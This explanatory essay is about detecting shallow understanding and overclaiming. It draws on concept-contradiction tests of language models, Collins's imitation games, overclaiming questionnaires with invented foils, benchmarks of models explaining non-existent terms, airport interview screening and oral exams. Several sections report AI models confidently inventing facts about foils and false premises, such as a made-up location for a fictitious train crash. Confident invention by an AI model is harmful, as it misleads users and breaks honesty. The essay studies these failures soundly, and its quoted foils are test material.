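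They doubled these figures as well, so that 0 means no contradictions and 1 is as bad as guessing. The average was 0.22, which means that models contradicted themselves 11% of the time, but scores varied widely. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, scored far lower, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.04 and o3-mini at 0.03. The paper concludes that models hold conflicting ideas of the same concept, but o3-mini, which contradicted itself only about three times in 200, showed little sign of this on the test.

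A further experiment needed no human markers. The researchers gave models questions from the MMLU benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, they had it write five related questions, answer them, and then write a second version of each answer with a subtle mistake. The same model then marked both versions without being told which was which. The researchers expected it to accept the original and reject the altered version, and they counted any other mark as a potemkin. The average potemkin rate was 0.62, again after doubling, so about 31% of the marks differed from the expected ones.

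Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound. They argue that if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection was wrong, so the model has made a mistake. If the model wrongly accepts its own bad answer, the test misses the mistake, so the true rate can only be higher.

This argument works for counting mistakes, but a mistake doesn't always mean that the model misunderstood the concept. A model might fail to insert an error when told to, and then be right to approve the result. The marker was also told to accept an answer only if it was completely correct, including the reasoning, which could lead a strict marker to reject a good answer for a loose phrase. The 0.62 figure is a bound only on the doubled scale, so it doesn't show that models got at least 62% of the questions wrong.

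If both tests measured confused concepts, models that did badly on one should tend to do badly on the other. They didn't.

| Model | Self-contradiction score | "Lower bound" score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |

Claude contradicted itself about its own examples more than almost any other model did, yet it had the best score of all nine models on the marking test. Scores on that test probably depend a lot on how well a model plants and spots errors, which is a separate skill from understanding concepts such as second cousins or supply and demand.

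### Evidence from later models

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and companies have since replaced them with much stronger ones, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. It is still unclear, though, whether models misunderstand concepts the way people do, and newer studies provide relevant evidence.

*CogGym* (2026) gives models published experiments on human thinking and compares their answers with those of the original participants. To see how close a match is possible, its researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with new people. The new participants' average answers accounted for 84% of the variation in the original ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accounted for 62%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to match people well or badly on the same experiments. Current models therefore respond somewhat like people, but they differ from people more than people differ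 from one another, so it is risky to assume that questions built around human mistakes will also expose models' mistakes. But *CogGym* compares responses in general, not just mistakes, and a model can answer differently from the average person because it is right more often.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) shows that models can understand a definition less well than their ability to recite it suggests. Researchers gave models definitions of software terms, some of which they had falsified, for instance by removing part of the meaning. For 69 of the falsified definitions, every model missed the problem. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. Sometimes the reasoning model filled in the missing part without saying so, and sometimes it noticed the problem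 in its reasoning but accepted the definition anyway. The researchers selected these cases because models failed on them, so the counts aren't failure rates. A helpful human reader will also fill in a missing phrase without noticing. But the test is a good one, because noticing that a plausible definition lacks something essential takes some idea of what the definition is for, not just the memory needed to recite it.

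*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes models taking the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models could quote the relevant rules but applied them badly to particular disputes, and their average accuracy on substance was below 40%. Judges who read the answers found "cardinal errors" in professional-sounding prose. A model used to mark the answers gave quite different grades from the judges. The paper concludes that legal reasoning can't be reduced to matching patterns in language, but one exam taken by 2025 models isn't enough to establish that.

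### Passing as someone who sees colour

So far, even the tasks that ask a candidate to use a concept have mostly been done in words. But much knowledge is practical, such as knowing how to tune an instrument or build a detector. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have spent years studying how far someone can get in such subjects through talk alone.

Collins and Evans (2016) use a three-person imitation game in *A thousand words is worth a picture*. The judge belongs to the group whose expertise is in question. The judge sends written questions to another member of the group, who answers naturally, and to an outsider, who pretends to belong, then has to say which is which. Judges make up their own questions, typically six to eight.

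Collins, Evans and their colleagues reported the first of these games in 2006, in *Experiments with interactional expertise*. Colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision, and judges with normal vision did no better than chance at picking them out. People without perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it, pretended to have it, and judges who had it could tell. In an interview quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), Collins attributes the first result to colour-blind people having spent their whole lives immersed in the language of people who see colour. Most people, by contrast, have hardly ever heard anyone discuss what perfect pitch is like.

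Collins tried the game himself after about a decade among physicists who study gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space made by moving massive objects. He and a physicist each answered seven questions about the field. Jim Giles reported in *Nature* in 2006 that of the nine physicists who compared the answers, seven couldn't decide and two chose Collins as the real physicist. According to *Expertise revisited I* (2016), the questions could not involve mathematics or algebra, nobody asked personal questions such as who his supervisor had been, and editing removed obvious signs of style. These conditions were fair for a test of what Collins could learn by talking, but they excluded many of the questions that would have exposed him most quickly.

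A result at chance doesn't prove that judges can't spot the pretender, because a small or clumsy experiment can produce the same result. If judges can spot the pretender 70% of the time, they would make seven or fewer correct choices in ten games about 60% of the time. Guessers would get seven or more right about 17% of the time, so ten games would often fail to distinguish good judges from guessers. In the late 1980s, Collins tried and failed to show that women were better than men at detecting men who pretended to be women. *Expertise revisited I* attributes the failure to the experiment's noisy design. With a better version of the game, both men and women can identify the pretender more often than they would by chance.

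### Was it the pretender or the judge?

Rodrigo Ribeiro, who had worked on the 2006 experiments, and Francisco Lima later argued that the games measure the judges at least as much as the pretenders. Colour-blind judges can ask about traffic lights. They know most people wrongly assume that colour-blind people tell the lights apart by position alone, so a pretender is likely to give that answer. Judges with normal vision seldom think about what colour-blind people believe, so they don't know what to ask.

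This makes it hard to compare the two sides of the game, because swapping the roles changes the judge as well as the pretender. Collins and Evans accept that judges matter, but reply that the colour-blind pretenders still had to give plausible answers, which they must have learned to do somehow. Even a judge who asks dull questions will catch somebody who knows nothing about colour, so the reply shows that the pretenders had learned something, but not how much.

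Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, separated the two more cleanly. They asked blind and sighted people to describe their thoughts while crossing a street, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Other people read the descriptions one at a time and judged whether each was genuine. These judges included blind people, sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around, and sighted people who rarely met anyone blind. Since all the judges worked from the same kind of material, any difference in their accuracy couldn't come from the questions they asked.

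The design also lets researchers separate a judge's skill from their leniency. Someone who calls every description genuine will be right about every honest speaker but will also accept every pretender. Arsal and colleagues therefore calculated how well each group told honest speakers from pretenders, and separately whether it leaned towards one answer. They found evidence that people can pick up this sort of knowledge by spending time with the group that has it. But the judges couldn't ask questions, and it is easier to prepare for a fixed scenario about a street than for questions from a stranger.

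### Whether fluency without practice is knowledge

The colour-blind pretenders had what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to do it. They contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, insists that interactional expertise supports sound technical judgements and is more than a convincing manner. Managers of large scientific projects choose between technologies they have never built, and reviewers assess experiments they have never run. Even a working physicist practises only one or two of the field's specialities and relies on conversation to understand the rest.

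Collins's argument with Barry Barish, who ran the American gravitational wave detector LIGO, shows what he means. LIGO was to have arms four kilometres long, and the team had built a prototype with 40-metre arms. Barish said that the prototype was already quiet enough and that making the arms a hundred times longer would provide the remaining sensitivity, so no unknown source of noise could stand in the way. Collins prints the argument and asks readers to work out what he should say next, but most people who have followed every step will be unable to.

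Collins replied by asking whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the arms that the full-sized detector would need. It hadn't. He then asked whether the new arrangement could bring noise that the prototype's results didn't show. Barish agreed that it could, though he considered such noise a tedious engineering problem rather than a fundamental obstacle. This is a much harder test than asking for an explanation, because the candidate has to find what is missing from someone else's explanation, on a point where no textbook gives the answer.

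Critics doubt that talk alone produced this ability. Ribeiro and Lima hold that deep understanding rests on practice, and they point out that even severely disabled people have bodies and take part in life. They discuss Madeleine, a blind woman with cerebral palsy whose fluency Collins had used as evidence for his view. She had felt hunger and affection, and people had fed and carried her. Collins and Evans reply that her understanding of other people's lives went well beyond what she had learned through her body, and must have come from conversation. They seem right about that, though the case can't show what a person with no bodily experience at all would understand.

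A 2021 study by Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and their colleagues, described in The Psychologist, tested blind and sighted people's knowledge of colour in more detail. The blind participants agreed less than the sighted ones about the common colours of things. But when asked whether two objects of the same kind would share a colour, and why things have the colours they have, both groups reasoned in much the same way, even about invented objects. The blind participants had evidently learned principles about colour that they could apply to new cases, although their knowledge of the colours of particular things was less complete.

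Interactional expertise therefore counts, by the definition used here, as knowledge of whatever it lets someone get right. Collins's question to Barish was correct and new, so Collins knew something about gravitational wave detectors, even if he couldn't have aligned a mirror in one. A colour-blind greengrocer may know that tomatoes redden as they ripen but be unable to sort a mixed tray by colour. An examiner who wants to know whether he can sort them needs to give him some to sort.

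A person can also be fluent in a subject without being right about it. Collins defines expertise as fluency in a community's ways of talking and acting, so he says that a person can be an expert in astrology just as much as in astronomy. Someone who passed as an astrologer would show that they had mastered what astrologers say, but this wouldn't make their predictions any more accurate. An imitation game therefore tests knowledge only to the extent that the people being imitated have it.

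Collins wrote in 2016 that fluent speech was still a distant dream for computers. Language models have since become fluent, mostly by reading, which he considers a poor substitute for conversation with specialists. One reason he gives is that everyone in a field ignores some published papers, which an outsider who only reads the journals can't tell from the rest. An examiner could test this by asking a model to pick the ignored papers out of a list. If Collins is right, a model that had read only the papers should do no better than guess, while one that had also read specialists arguing with one another might do quite well.

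## Asking about things that do not exist

Nine people who watched the Dr Fox lecture said they had read the speaker's publications, although the organisers had invented him and he had none. An examiner can test for such false claims deliberately by using foils, which are invented items placed among real ones. If a candidate claims to have read an invented book, the examiner already knows the claim is false, whereas checking a claim about a real book takes effort.

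### The overclaiming technique

In 1972 Phillips and Clancy asked people in a consumer survey how familiar they were with a set of items, none of which existed. This caught people who exaggerated, but a list of only invented items can't show what anyone does know. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) mixes real items with invented ones, called foils. Its questionnaire has 150 items in ten categories, and people rate their familiarity with each item from 0 (never heard of it) to 6 (know it very well). In every category, 3 of the 15 items are foils. The physical sciences list includes plate tectonics, hydroponics and photons, along with the foils "cholarine", "ultra-lipid" and "plates of parallax".

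Let H be the share of real items that a person claims to know, and F the share of foils. Two scores follow:

accuracy: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z finds the point on the bell-shaped normal curve that has a given share of the area to its left. It expresses that point as a number of standard deviations above or below the mean, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

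The formulas assume that every item feels familiar to some degree, and that a person claims to know it if the feeling is strong enough. Real items feel more familiar than foils on average, and d′ is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. The other score, c, measures how strong the feeling must be before the person claims to know an item. A low or negative c means the person makes such claims readily.

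| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Real items claimed (H) | 90% | 60% |
| Foils claimed (F) | 60% | 10% |
| z(H) | 1.28 | 0.25 |
| z(F) | 0.25 | −1.28 |
| Accuracy (d′) | 1.03 | 1.53 |
| Bias (c) | −0.77 | 0.51 |

Candidate A claims more real items, but B is better at telling real items from foils. If B became as lenient as A and claimed 60% of the foils, the theory predicts that she would claim 96% of the real items.

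A candidate who is better at telling real items from foils doesn't necessarily know more. Suppose instead that people either recognise an item or don't, and that they bluff about unfamiliar real items as often as about foils. A would then recognise 75% of the real items and claim 60% of the rest by bluffing, so he would claim 90% in all. B would recognise only about 56%. On this assumption A knows more, although his claims are less trustworthy. The examiner can check whether he does by asking both candidates to explain some of the real items they claimed.

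Paulhus and colleagues calculate both scores at each of the six possible cut-offs on the rating scale and average the results. They also reverse the sign of c, so that a higher score means more claiming. *A Brief Guide to Scoring an Overclaiming Questionnaire* omits the minus sign from its formula for the same reason. Anyone comparing studies needs to check which version the researchers used.

### What the scores say about people

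Paulhus and Harms (2004), in *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique*, report that accuracy correlated with IQ scores at 0.39 to 0.57 in studies of Canadian students. In one study, the correlation was 0.54 for the verbal IQ questions and 0.28 for the others. Accuracy also correlated with course grades, and its link with IQ held when students filled in the questionnaire at home, where they could have looked things up. These are strong results for a questionnaire of about 15 minutes, though Paulhus and Harms stop short of recommending it as a substitute for an IQ test.

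Recognising a term is much easier than understanding it. Feynman's physics students would rightly have given "refractive index" a high rating. The technique is better for checking how far to believe people's claims than for finding out what they can do with a subject.

Telling people about the foils doesn't spoil the test. Paulhus and colleagues warned some of 239 students that certain items did not exist, and told the others only that certain items were very difficult. The warned students claimed less knowledge. Paulhus and Harms, describing an experiment that also had 239 students, found almost the same correlation between accuracy and IQ with a warning (0.45) as without one (0.47). Their results section reports lower accuracy for the warned students, which contradicts the higher accuracy reported in their discussion. They recommend warning everybody, so that rumours about the foils can't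 give some people an advantage.

People claim to know more when they want to impress. In another experiment, 76 students answered one version honestly and then a second version with instructions to make the best impression they could. Their bias scores rose, even though the researchers had told all of them about the foils.

But claiming a foil doesn't prove that a person is lying. In the first study by Paulhus and colleagues, students who had little to gain claimed at least slight familiarity with 25% of the foils, compared with 44% of the real items. At that rate, a person shown three foils has a 58% chance of claiming at least one. Some of these claims are honest mistakes. Paulhus and colleagues point out that "cholarine" may attract people who have heard of chlorine, and that some may take it for a misprint. Someone who has never heard of chlorine wouldn't make that mistake, so knowing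 about a real thing can make a person more likely to claim a foil.

Paulhus and colleagues interpret the bias score as a measure of self-flattery, partly because it correlated with a test of narcissism. But they say they kept foils that helped separate narcissists from other people, which would strengthen that correlation. Later researchers have often failed to find the correlation.

### Job applicants

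Employers would like to use foils to catch applicants who exaggerate, but early studies gave conflicting results. Bing and colleagues found in 2011 that overclaiming was a sign of faking, while Feeney and Goffin found hardly any connection in 2015. *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)* (Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues, 2019) points out that both studies used academic questionnaires. Bing's participants were pretending to apply to a university, where academic knowledge would help, but Feeney and Goffin's were pretending to apply for a job in a shop, so they had little reason to claim such knowledge.

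In *The utility of overclaiming questionnaires depends on the fit between test content*, Hoffmann, Diedenhofen and Müller (2022) tested this explanation by giving 432 people the same general knowledge questionnaire with different instructions. People told to imagine applying to be a science journalist overclaimed most, followed by those imagining applying to be a psychotherapist, and then those told to answer honestly. Dunlop and colleagues got a similar result by keeping the job the same and changing the questionnaire. They also studied 519 real applicants to be firefighters and found that those who overclaimed on job-related items tended to show other signs of presenting themselves too favourably, though nobody knows how these applicants would have answered with no job at stake.

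*Detecting Applicant Faking With a Context-Specific Overclaiming Questionnaire* reports an experiment in which 123 people rated psychological terms, some of them invented, such as "visnophobia". They answered honestly first and then as if applying for a generous psychology scholarship. When they were trying to impress, average bias, with the sign reversed, rose from −0.95 to 0.52, while accuracy barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.37. Putting these averages back into the formulas gives a rough estimate that a typical person went from claiming 23% of the real terms and 12% of the invented ones to claiming 76% and 63%. An employer who counted only the real terms would mistake this exaggeration for a large gain in knowledge.

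The instructions invited people to exaggerate, and real applicants may be more afraid of getting caught. The same paper also reviews work by two research groups who found that overclaiming had little to do with cheating on a knowledge test or with deliberate self-promotion. It also cites Watts and colleagues, who found that overclaiming didn't predict later sales performance, even when the items fitted the sales job. Foils can show that a group of applicants is exaggerating, but claiming to know a single foil is a poor reason to reject someone.

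### Sixty thousand invented terms

Examiners usually ask an AI model about an invented thing directly and check whether the answer treats it as real. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains 62,411 invented items for this purpose, of which 36,901 are terms and 25,510 are names of things such as events and places.

The researchers made the terms by replacing half the words in a real term with other words, some of which they had made by splicing words together. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", and changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". They made names by joining a common pattern to a rarer word or phrase from the same category, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then searched for each candidate, with four styles of capitalisation, in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded the 28% of the 109,573 candidates that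 appeared at least once. They also removed some of the remaining names so that no pattern appeared too often.

Jung and Gonen asked six widely used models of moderate size several kinds of question about each foil. Another model judged whether each answer treated the foil as real or showed enough doubt. On average, the six models treated the foil as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. One model, Gemma 3, raises both averages a lot. Without it, they would be about 10% and 23%.

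Jung and Gonen think the second question gets more invented answers because it assumes that the thing exists. That is probably part of the reason, but asking when something happened also assumes that it exists, and Llama 3.1 supplied dates only 1.4% of the time, although it said foils existed 10% of the time. The wording of a term often suggests a meaning but seldom a date, so a meaning is easier to make up.

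Newer and larger models did not reliably do better. The table gives results for a subset of 1,060 invented terms.

| Model | Said the term exists | Explained what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 14% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 11% | 51% |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 3% | 8% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 4% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% |
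| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% |

The two newest models here are Flash versions, which Google designs to be fast and cheap, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. Extra training in a specialised field didn't reliably help. A medical version of one model invented less than the original, but medical and legal versions of another invented more.

Reasoning models also did badly when the question assumed that the term was real. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-OSS 20B answered that only 4% of the terms existed but explained 55% of them. At the medium setting it explained 41%, but this may not be an improvement, because the researchers excluded the fifth of its answers about meaning that ran past the length limit.

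### Questions with a false premise

A false-premise question assumes something untrue, such as that the thing it asks about exists. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) put 110 such questions to the small language model that Apple lets developers use on its devices. The model declined to answer or challenged the premise 31% of the time. The other 69% of the time, it made up an answer and always stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100.

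The researchers also asked 150 ordinary questions that have answers, and the model refused only one. These controls matter because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the false-premise questions.

Pandey and colleagues don't apply the overclaiming formulas, but their controls make it possible to do so. Counting every attempt to answer as a claim, H is 99.3% and F is 69.1%, which gives a d′ of about 2.0 and a c of about −1.5. The model was therefore much more likely to answer when an answer existed, and its main fault was a very strong tendency to answer. If the controls were otherwise similar to the false-premise questions, then by this calculation the model often had some sign that a question was bad and answered anyway. The researchers instead describe the problem as a failure to recognise which questions it shouldn't answer.

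Three other small models made up confident answers to between 7% and 26% of the false-premise questions. Part of the gap between these models and Apple's may come from how they state their confidence. Apple's model nearly always gave a figure close to 99, while an answer that a rival invented with a stated confidence of 70 would not have been counted.

Asking the same question several times exposes many invented answers. Pandey and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and accepted a result only if the answers agreed well enough. On a set of 76 false-premise questions, this cut confident inventions from 75% to 3%. But the model's answers to ordinary factual questions varied too, and the rule accepted only 28% of them. Inconsistent answers are therefore a reason for doubt, but they don't show that the thing asked about is imaginary.

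### Playing along with the question

Someone may answer a question about a foil without believing the foil exists. A student may think it rude to correct an examiner, or assume the examiner made a slip. A model trained to be helpful may do something similar. When Jung and Gonen asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 answered North Tarrytown, New York.

The results for Gemini 3.6 Flash suggest that this is common. It explained 42% of the invented terms but said that only 6% existed. So it explained at least 35% of the terms without saying they were real when asked directly. An examiner who wants to know what a person or model believes should therefore ask both what a term means and whether it exists, in separate conversations if the examinee is a model. Foils can also be used in longer conversations. For example, one five-turn questioning protocol includes an invented claim.

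Asking directly whether something "actually exists" is itself a surface cue that the answer is no, because people rarely ask this unless they doubt it.

Some answers counted as inventions are also sensible guesses stated too confidently, which is a much smaller fault than making up a train crash. For example, one of the foils is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a doctor who had never seen the phrase could reasonably explain it as skin inflammation caused by the drug. The judging model was supposed to accept that explanation if it came with enough doubt, and to count it as an invention if it didn't.

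An answer that expresses doubt can still contain false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 answers that had passed as suitably doubtful, and 17% of them contained a false claim about something related. Mistral's answer about the Delta crash described it as not widely known, then gave an account of a collision with a shuttle train at Los Angeles airport.

### When a foil turns out to be real

No search can prove that something doesn't exist. The documents that Jung and Gonen searched go up to 2023, so their search would miss anything named later. The researchers also used a model with web search to look up 2,260 of the foils, and it classified 4.6% as real. In another check, 6.9% had a close variant in the documents, such as "vibration coefficients" for the invented "vibratory coefficients". Removing either group hardly changed the results.

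Errors at this rate have little effect on an average over thousands of questions, but they could be serious for a single applicant. If an applicant claims to know three foils and one is a real product that the examiner has never heard of, the applicant may be better informed than the examiner. Before counting a claim against an applicant, the examiner should ask what the thing is and check the answer.

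Foils also become less reliable once they are published. Paulhus and Harms printed "cholarine" with an asterisk marking it as invented, so a model trained on their paper could reject it from memory. Jung and Gonen plan to release the program that made their foils so that examiners can produce new ones.

### Why the list needs obscure real items

An examinee who denies knowing anything will never claim to know a foil. In Jung and Gonen's results, the models that invented least, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, also tended to decline more questions about real things, so some of their apparent honesty was caution.

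If someone denies knowing every item, H and F are both zero, so z is infinite and d′ can't be calculated. *A Brief Guide to Scoring an Overclaiming Questionnaire* recommends a standard correction, which adds half a claim to each count and one item to each total. With 120 real items and 30 foils, someone who denies everything then gets a d′ of about −0.5, and someone who claims everything gets about +0.5, though neither has distinguished real items from foils. These scores differ from zero only because the list contains more real items than foils, so an examiner should ignore d′ for anyone who gives the same answer throughout.

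Adding famous real items is enough to expose someone who denies everything, but not someone who knows only the famous items. Here are three invented examinees:

| | Famous items claimed | Obscure real items claimed | Foils claimed | d′, obscure items against foils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Cautious beginner | 100% | 10% | 5% | 0.4 |
| Bluffer | 100% | 80% | 75% | 0.2 |

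The list needs obscure items as well as famous ones, because otherwise a beginner would do as well as an expert. It also needs foils, because a bluffer could match the expert on a list of real items by claiming to know them all.

Jung and Gonen asked models about rare real things, defined as those appearing no more than 15 times in the documents. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of item, the rate at which models declined to answer about foils correlated strongly with the rate for rare things (0.78) and only weakly with the rate for common things (0.31). They conclude that researchers can use foils in place of rare things to study how models handle rare things.

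This is a warning to examiners that models may treat rare real things and foils alike. If a model declines to answer about both equally often, its refusals don't indicate whether a thing exists. To check for this, the examiner has to compare the two refusal rates directly. A correlation between them isn't enough, because they could rise and fall together while one stayed well above the other.

The obscure real items should also look like the foils. Two people rated a sample of Jung and Gonen's items and judged the invented names vaguer than the rare real ones, at 2.6 against 3.6 on a five-point scale. A model might reject "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital" just because it reads badly. To prevent this, the examiner can include real things whose names sound made up, such as the death-inducing signaling complex, a group of proteins that helps to kill cells.

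## Follow-up questions, cross-examination and oral exams

A list of foils loses its value once candidates have seen it. Follow-up questions are harder to leak because the examiner chooses each one based on the previous answer. Someone who has memorised an opening statement should therefore run out of material as the questioning continues. University examiners and barristers have long relied on this, and some examiners now use AI models to ask the questions.

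### Turing's sonnet

Turing noted in his 1950 paper that people already used his imitation game, without the human competitor, as the viva voce, or oral exam, to find out whether someone really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He was answering the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet out of feeling. Turing suggested questioning the machine about its sonnet and imagined how the conversation might go.

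The imaginary sonnet opens with Shakespeare's line comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator then asks whether Mr Pickwick, the cheerful hero of a Dickens novel, reminds the witness of Christmas, and the witness agrees that he does, in a way. The interrogator says that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The witness answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

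A student could answer the first question with a stock remark about metre. The second question rules out that answer, so the witness has to find a different reason. The witness then answers a harmless-looking question about Mr Pickwick before seeing why the interrogator asked it. The interrogator sets that answer against the earlier one about winter, and the witness has to explain how both can be true. A memorised commentary on the sonnet would hardly cover this last point, which arises only from what the witness has just said.

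Turing wrote both parts of the dialogue, so it illustrates a good oral exam but doesn't show that such exams work. A language model has probably seen the dialogue in training, so an examiner testing one would need to use a new poem.

### What a follow-up can ask for

Suppose a candidate says that ice floats because it is less dense than water. The examiner could ask for any of the following:

| Request | Follow-up question | Good answer | Why it is costly to prepare for |
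|---|---|---|---|
| A reason | Why is ice less dense? | Its molecules lock into an open structure that takes up more room | Each reason may need another behind it |
| A detail | How much of an iceberg is under water? | About nine-tenths | There are many details to learn |
| An example | What other solid floats on its own liquid? | Silicon | The examiner may rule out the textbook example |
| A changed case | Would ice float in pure alcohol? | No, alcohol is less dense than ice | Nobody can list every possible change |
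| A link to an earlier answer | If ice takes up more room than water, does the level in a glass fall as floating ice melts? | No, the meltwater exactly fills the space that the submerged part took up | The answer has to fit everything said so far |

A faker would need 780 prepared answers (5 + 25 + 125 + 625) to cover five possible follow-ups to every answer through four rounds. The same growth makes Block's table impossible. Keeping an invented story consistent is also hard work, since ten statements form 45 pairs that might conflict. Someone who knows the subject, or is telling the truth, doesn't have to check the pairs, because the facts already fit together.

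Real examiners are often more predictable than this. A candidate can foresee "Can you give an example?" and memorise one for each topic. Reasons can be memorised too, since textbooks usually print them next to the facts. Questions that change the case or link back to earlier answers are harder to foresee. Asking for details can also cause false fails, because people forget dates and figures even in subjects they understand well. But a follow-up can prevent a false fail by showing that the candidate misread the original question.

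### Catching false passengers

Ormerod and Dando (2015), in *Finding a needle in a haystack*, tested follow-up questions in a randomised trial at European airports. Under the usual screening method, agents ask every passenger the same questions about luggage and travel plans and watch for signs such as fidgeting. Under the new method, Controlled Cognitive Engagement, agents check whether passengers know what they should know if their account of themselves is true.

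The interview begins as a friendly chat. Once the passenger has committed to a story, the agent asks about something they should know if it is true. For example, the agent might ask someone who claims to have studied at Oxford how to get from the railway station to the university by public transport (Bower, *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers*). Dando and Ormerod (2020), in *Aviation security by consent using the Controlled Cognitive Engagement (CCE) alternative screening*, call these questions "unexpected tests of expected knowledge". Honest passengers can answer them without having prepared.

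The researchers randomly assigned 79 of 162 agents to two weeks of training in the new method, while the other 83 carried on as before. Over eight months, 204 mock passengers joined the queues with real tickets and false life stories. The University of Wolverhampton's *New airport security screening method more than 20 times as successful* (2014) describes one who posed as a telecommunications engineer flying to Chicago for an amateur fencing competition. The mock passengers, who included acting students and undercover detectives, had a week to research their stories. They earned £60 for taking part and another £60 if they got past the agent.

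Agents using the new method caught 66% of the mock passengers, compared with less than 5% for agents using the usual one. The trained agents' detection rate rose from 60% in the first month to 72% in the sixth, while the other agents' rate fell from 6% to zero.

In recordings of 120 genuine passengers at Heathrow, Dando and Ormerod found that agents using the new method asked about 10 questions on average and got about 203 words in reply. Agents using the usual method asked about 27 questions and got 26 words. Both kinds of interview took roughly three minutes, but one-word answers give the agent nothing to follow up.

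Bower reports that agents flagged only a fraction of 1% of genuine passengers under either method. Nobody knows how many of those passengers were lying, so this isn't quite a false-alarm rate. But it shows that the trained agents weren't catching liars simply by suspecting everybody. That would have been a bad strategy, because they met only one mock passenger for every thousand genuine ones.

When liars are this rare, even this method would mostly flag honest people. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 passengers are lying and that agents flag half of 1% of the honest ones. The new method would catch 66 liars and flag about 500 honest passengers, so about 12% of those flagged would be liars. The usual method would flag a similar number of honest passengers but catch at most five liars, or about 1% of those flagged. A liar would be about 132 times as likely as an honest passenger to be flagged under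 the new method (the likelihood ratio), and at most 10 times as likely under the usual one. A flag from the new method is enough to justify a second check but not an accusation.

The trial leaves some doubt about why the new method worked. The agents who used it had two weeks of training while the others had none, so some of the gain may have come from extra attention and enthusiasm. The psychologist Mark Frank told Bower that audio recordings can't show whether agents also picked up on how passengers looked. He added that the mock passengers had little to fear, so they may have shown less nervousness than real criminals would, which would put the usual method at a disadvantage.

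The reported counts are also hard to reconcile. Bower says that agents using the usual method stopped ten mock passengers. That would be nearly 10% if half of the 204 faced that method, but 5% if 200 did, the number per method given in slides that Ormerod and Dando presented in 2015. The gap between the methods is large either way.

According to the same slides, a company called Controlled Cognitive Engagement Ltd markets Ormerod and Dando's products, so the people who designed and tested the method stood to gain from a good result. Randomisation protects against some kinds of bias, but a successful trial by researchers with nothing to sell would be more convincing. Tim Levine, who studies deception, told Inside Science (*New Airport Screening Method Catches More Than 20 Times As Many Liars*, 2014) that the results were "jaw-dropping" if taken at face value. He wanted more detail about the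 technique, but thought airports should adopt it straight away and keep checking how well it worked.

### Questions a liar doesn't expect

The airport method draws on laboratory research into unexpected questions. Liars rehearse, and according to CREST, a British research centre on security threats, a planned lie shows fewer signs of deception than a spontaneous one. But rehearsal helps only if the liar anticipates the questions.

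In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) separately interviewed pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant. Some pairs had eaten the lunch and others had made it up. The interviewer began with questions that liars would expect, such as what they had done there, then asked unexpected ones about places and times, such as where they had sat in relation to the front door. Each person also had to draw the restaurant's layout. By comparing partners' answers to the unexpected questions, the researchers could correctly classify up to 80% of the liars and truth-tellers, compared with 50% by guessing. The drawings worked particularly well, presumably because liars preparing a story together rarely discuss where the tables were.

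The 80% figure comes from comparing answers afterwards, which is easier than spotting a liar during a conversation. In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018), 60 students carried out a task that involved fetching boxes from a building on the far side of a university campus, and another 60 read the instructions and pretended to have done it. Ten doctoral students interviewed them, asking either questions the liars would expect or unexpected ones about planning or about places and times. The interviewers who asked unexpected questions were no better than chance at telling who was lying. People who read transcripts of those interviews did better, especially when the questions were about places and times.

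Parkhouse and Ormerod also discuss an earlier analysis of many studies, which found that techniques of this kind were 71% accurate, compared with 56% for ordinary interviews. Levine and colleagues re-examined the results and found that the 71% average combined statistical classification of transcripts, which was 78% accurate, with human judgments, which were 62% accurate.

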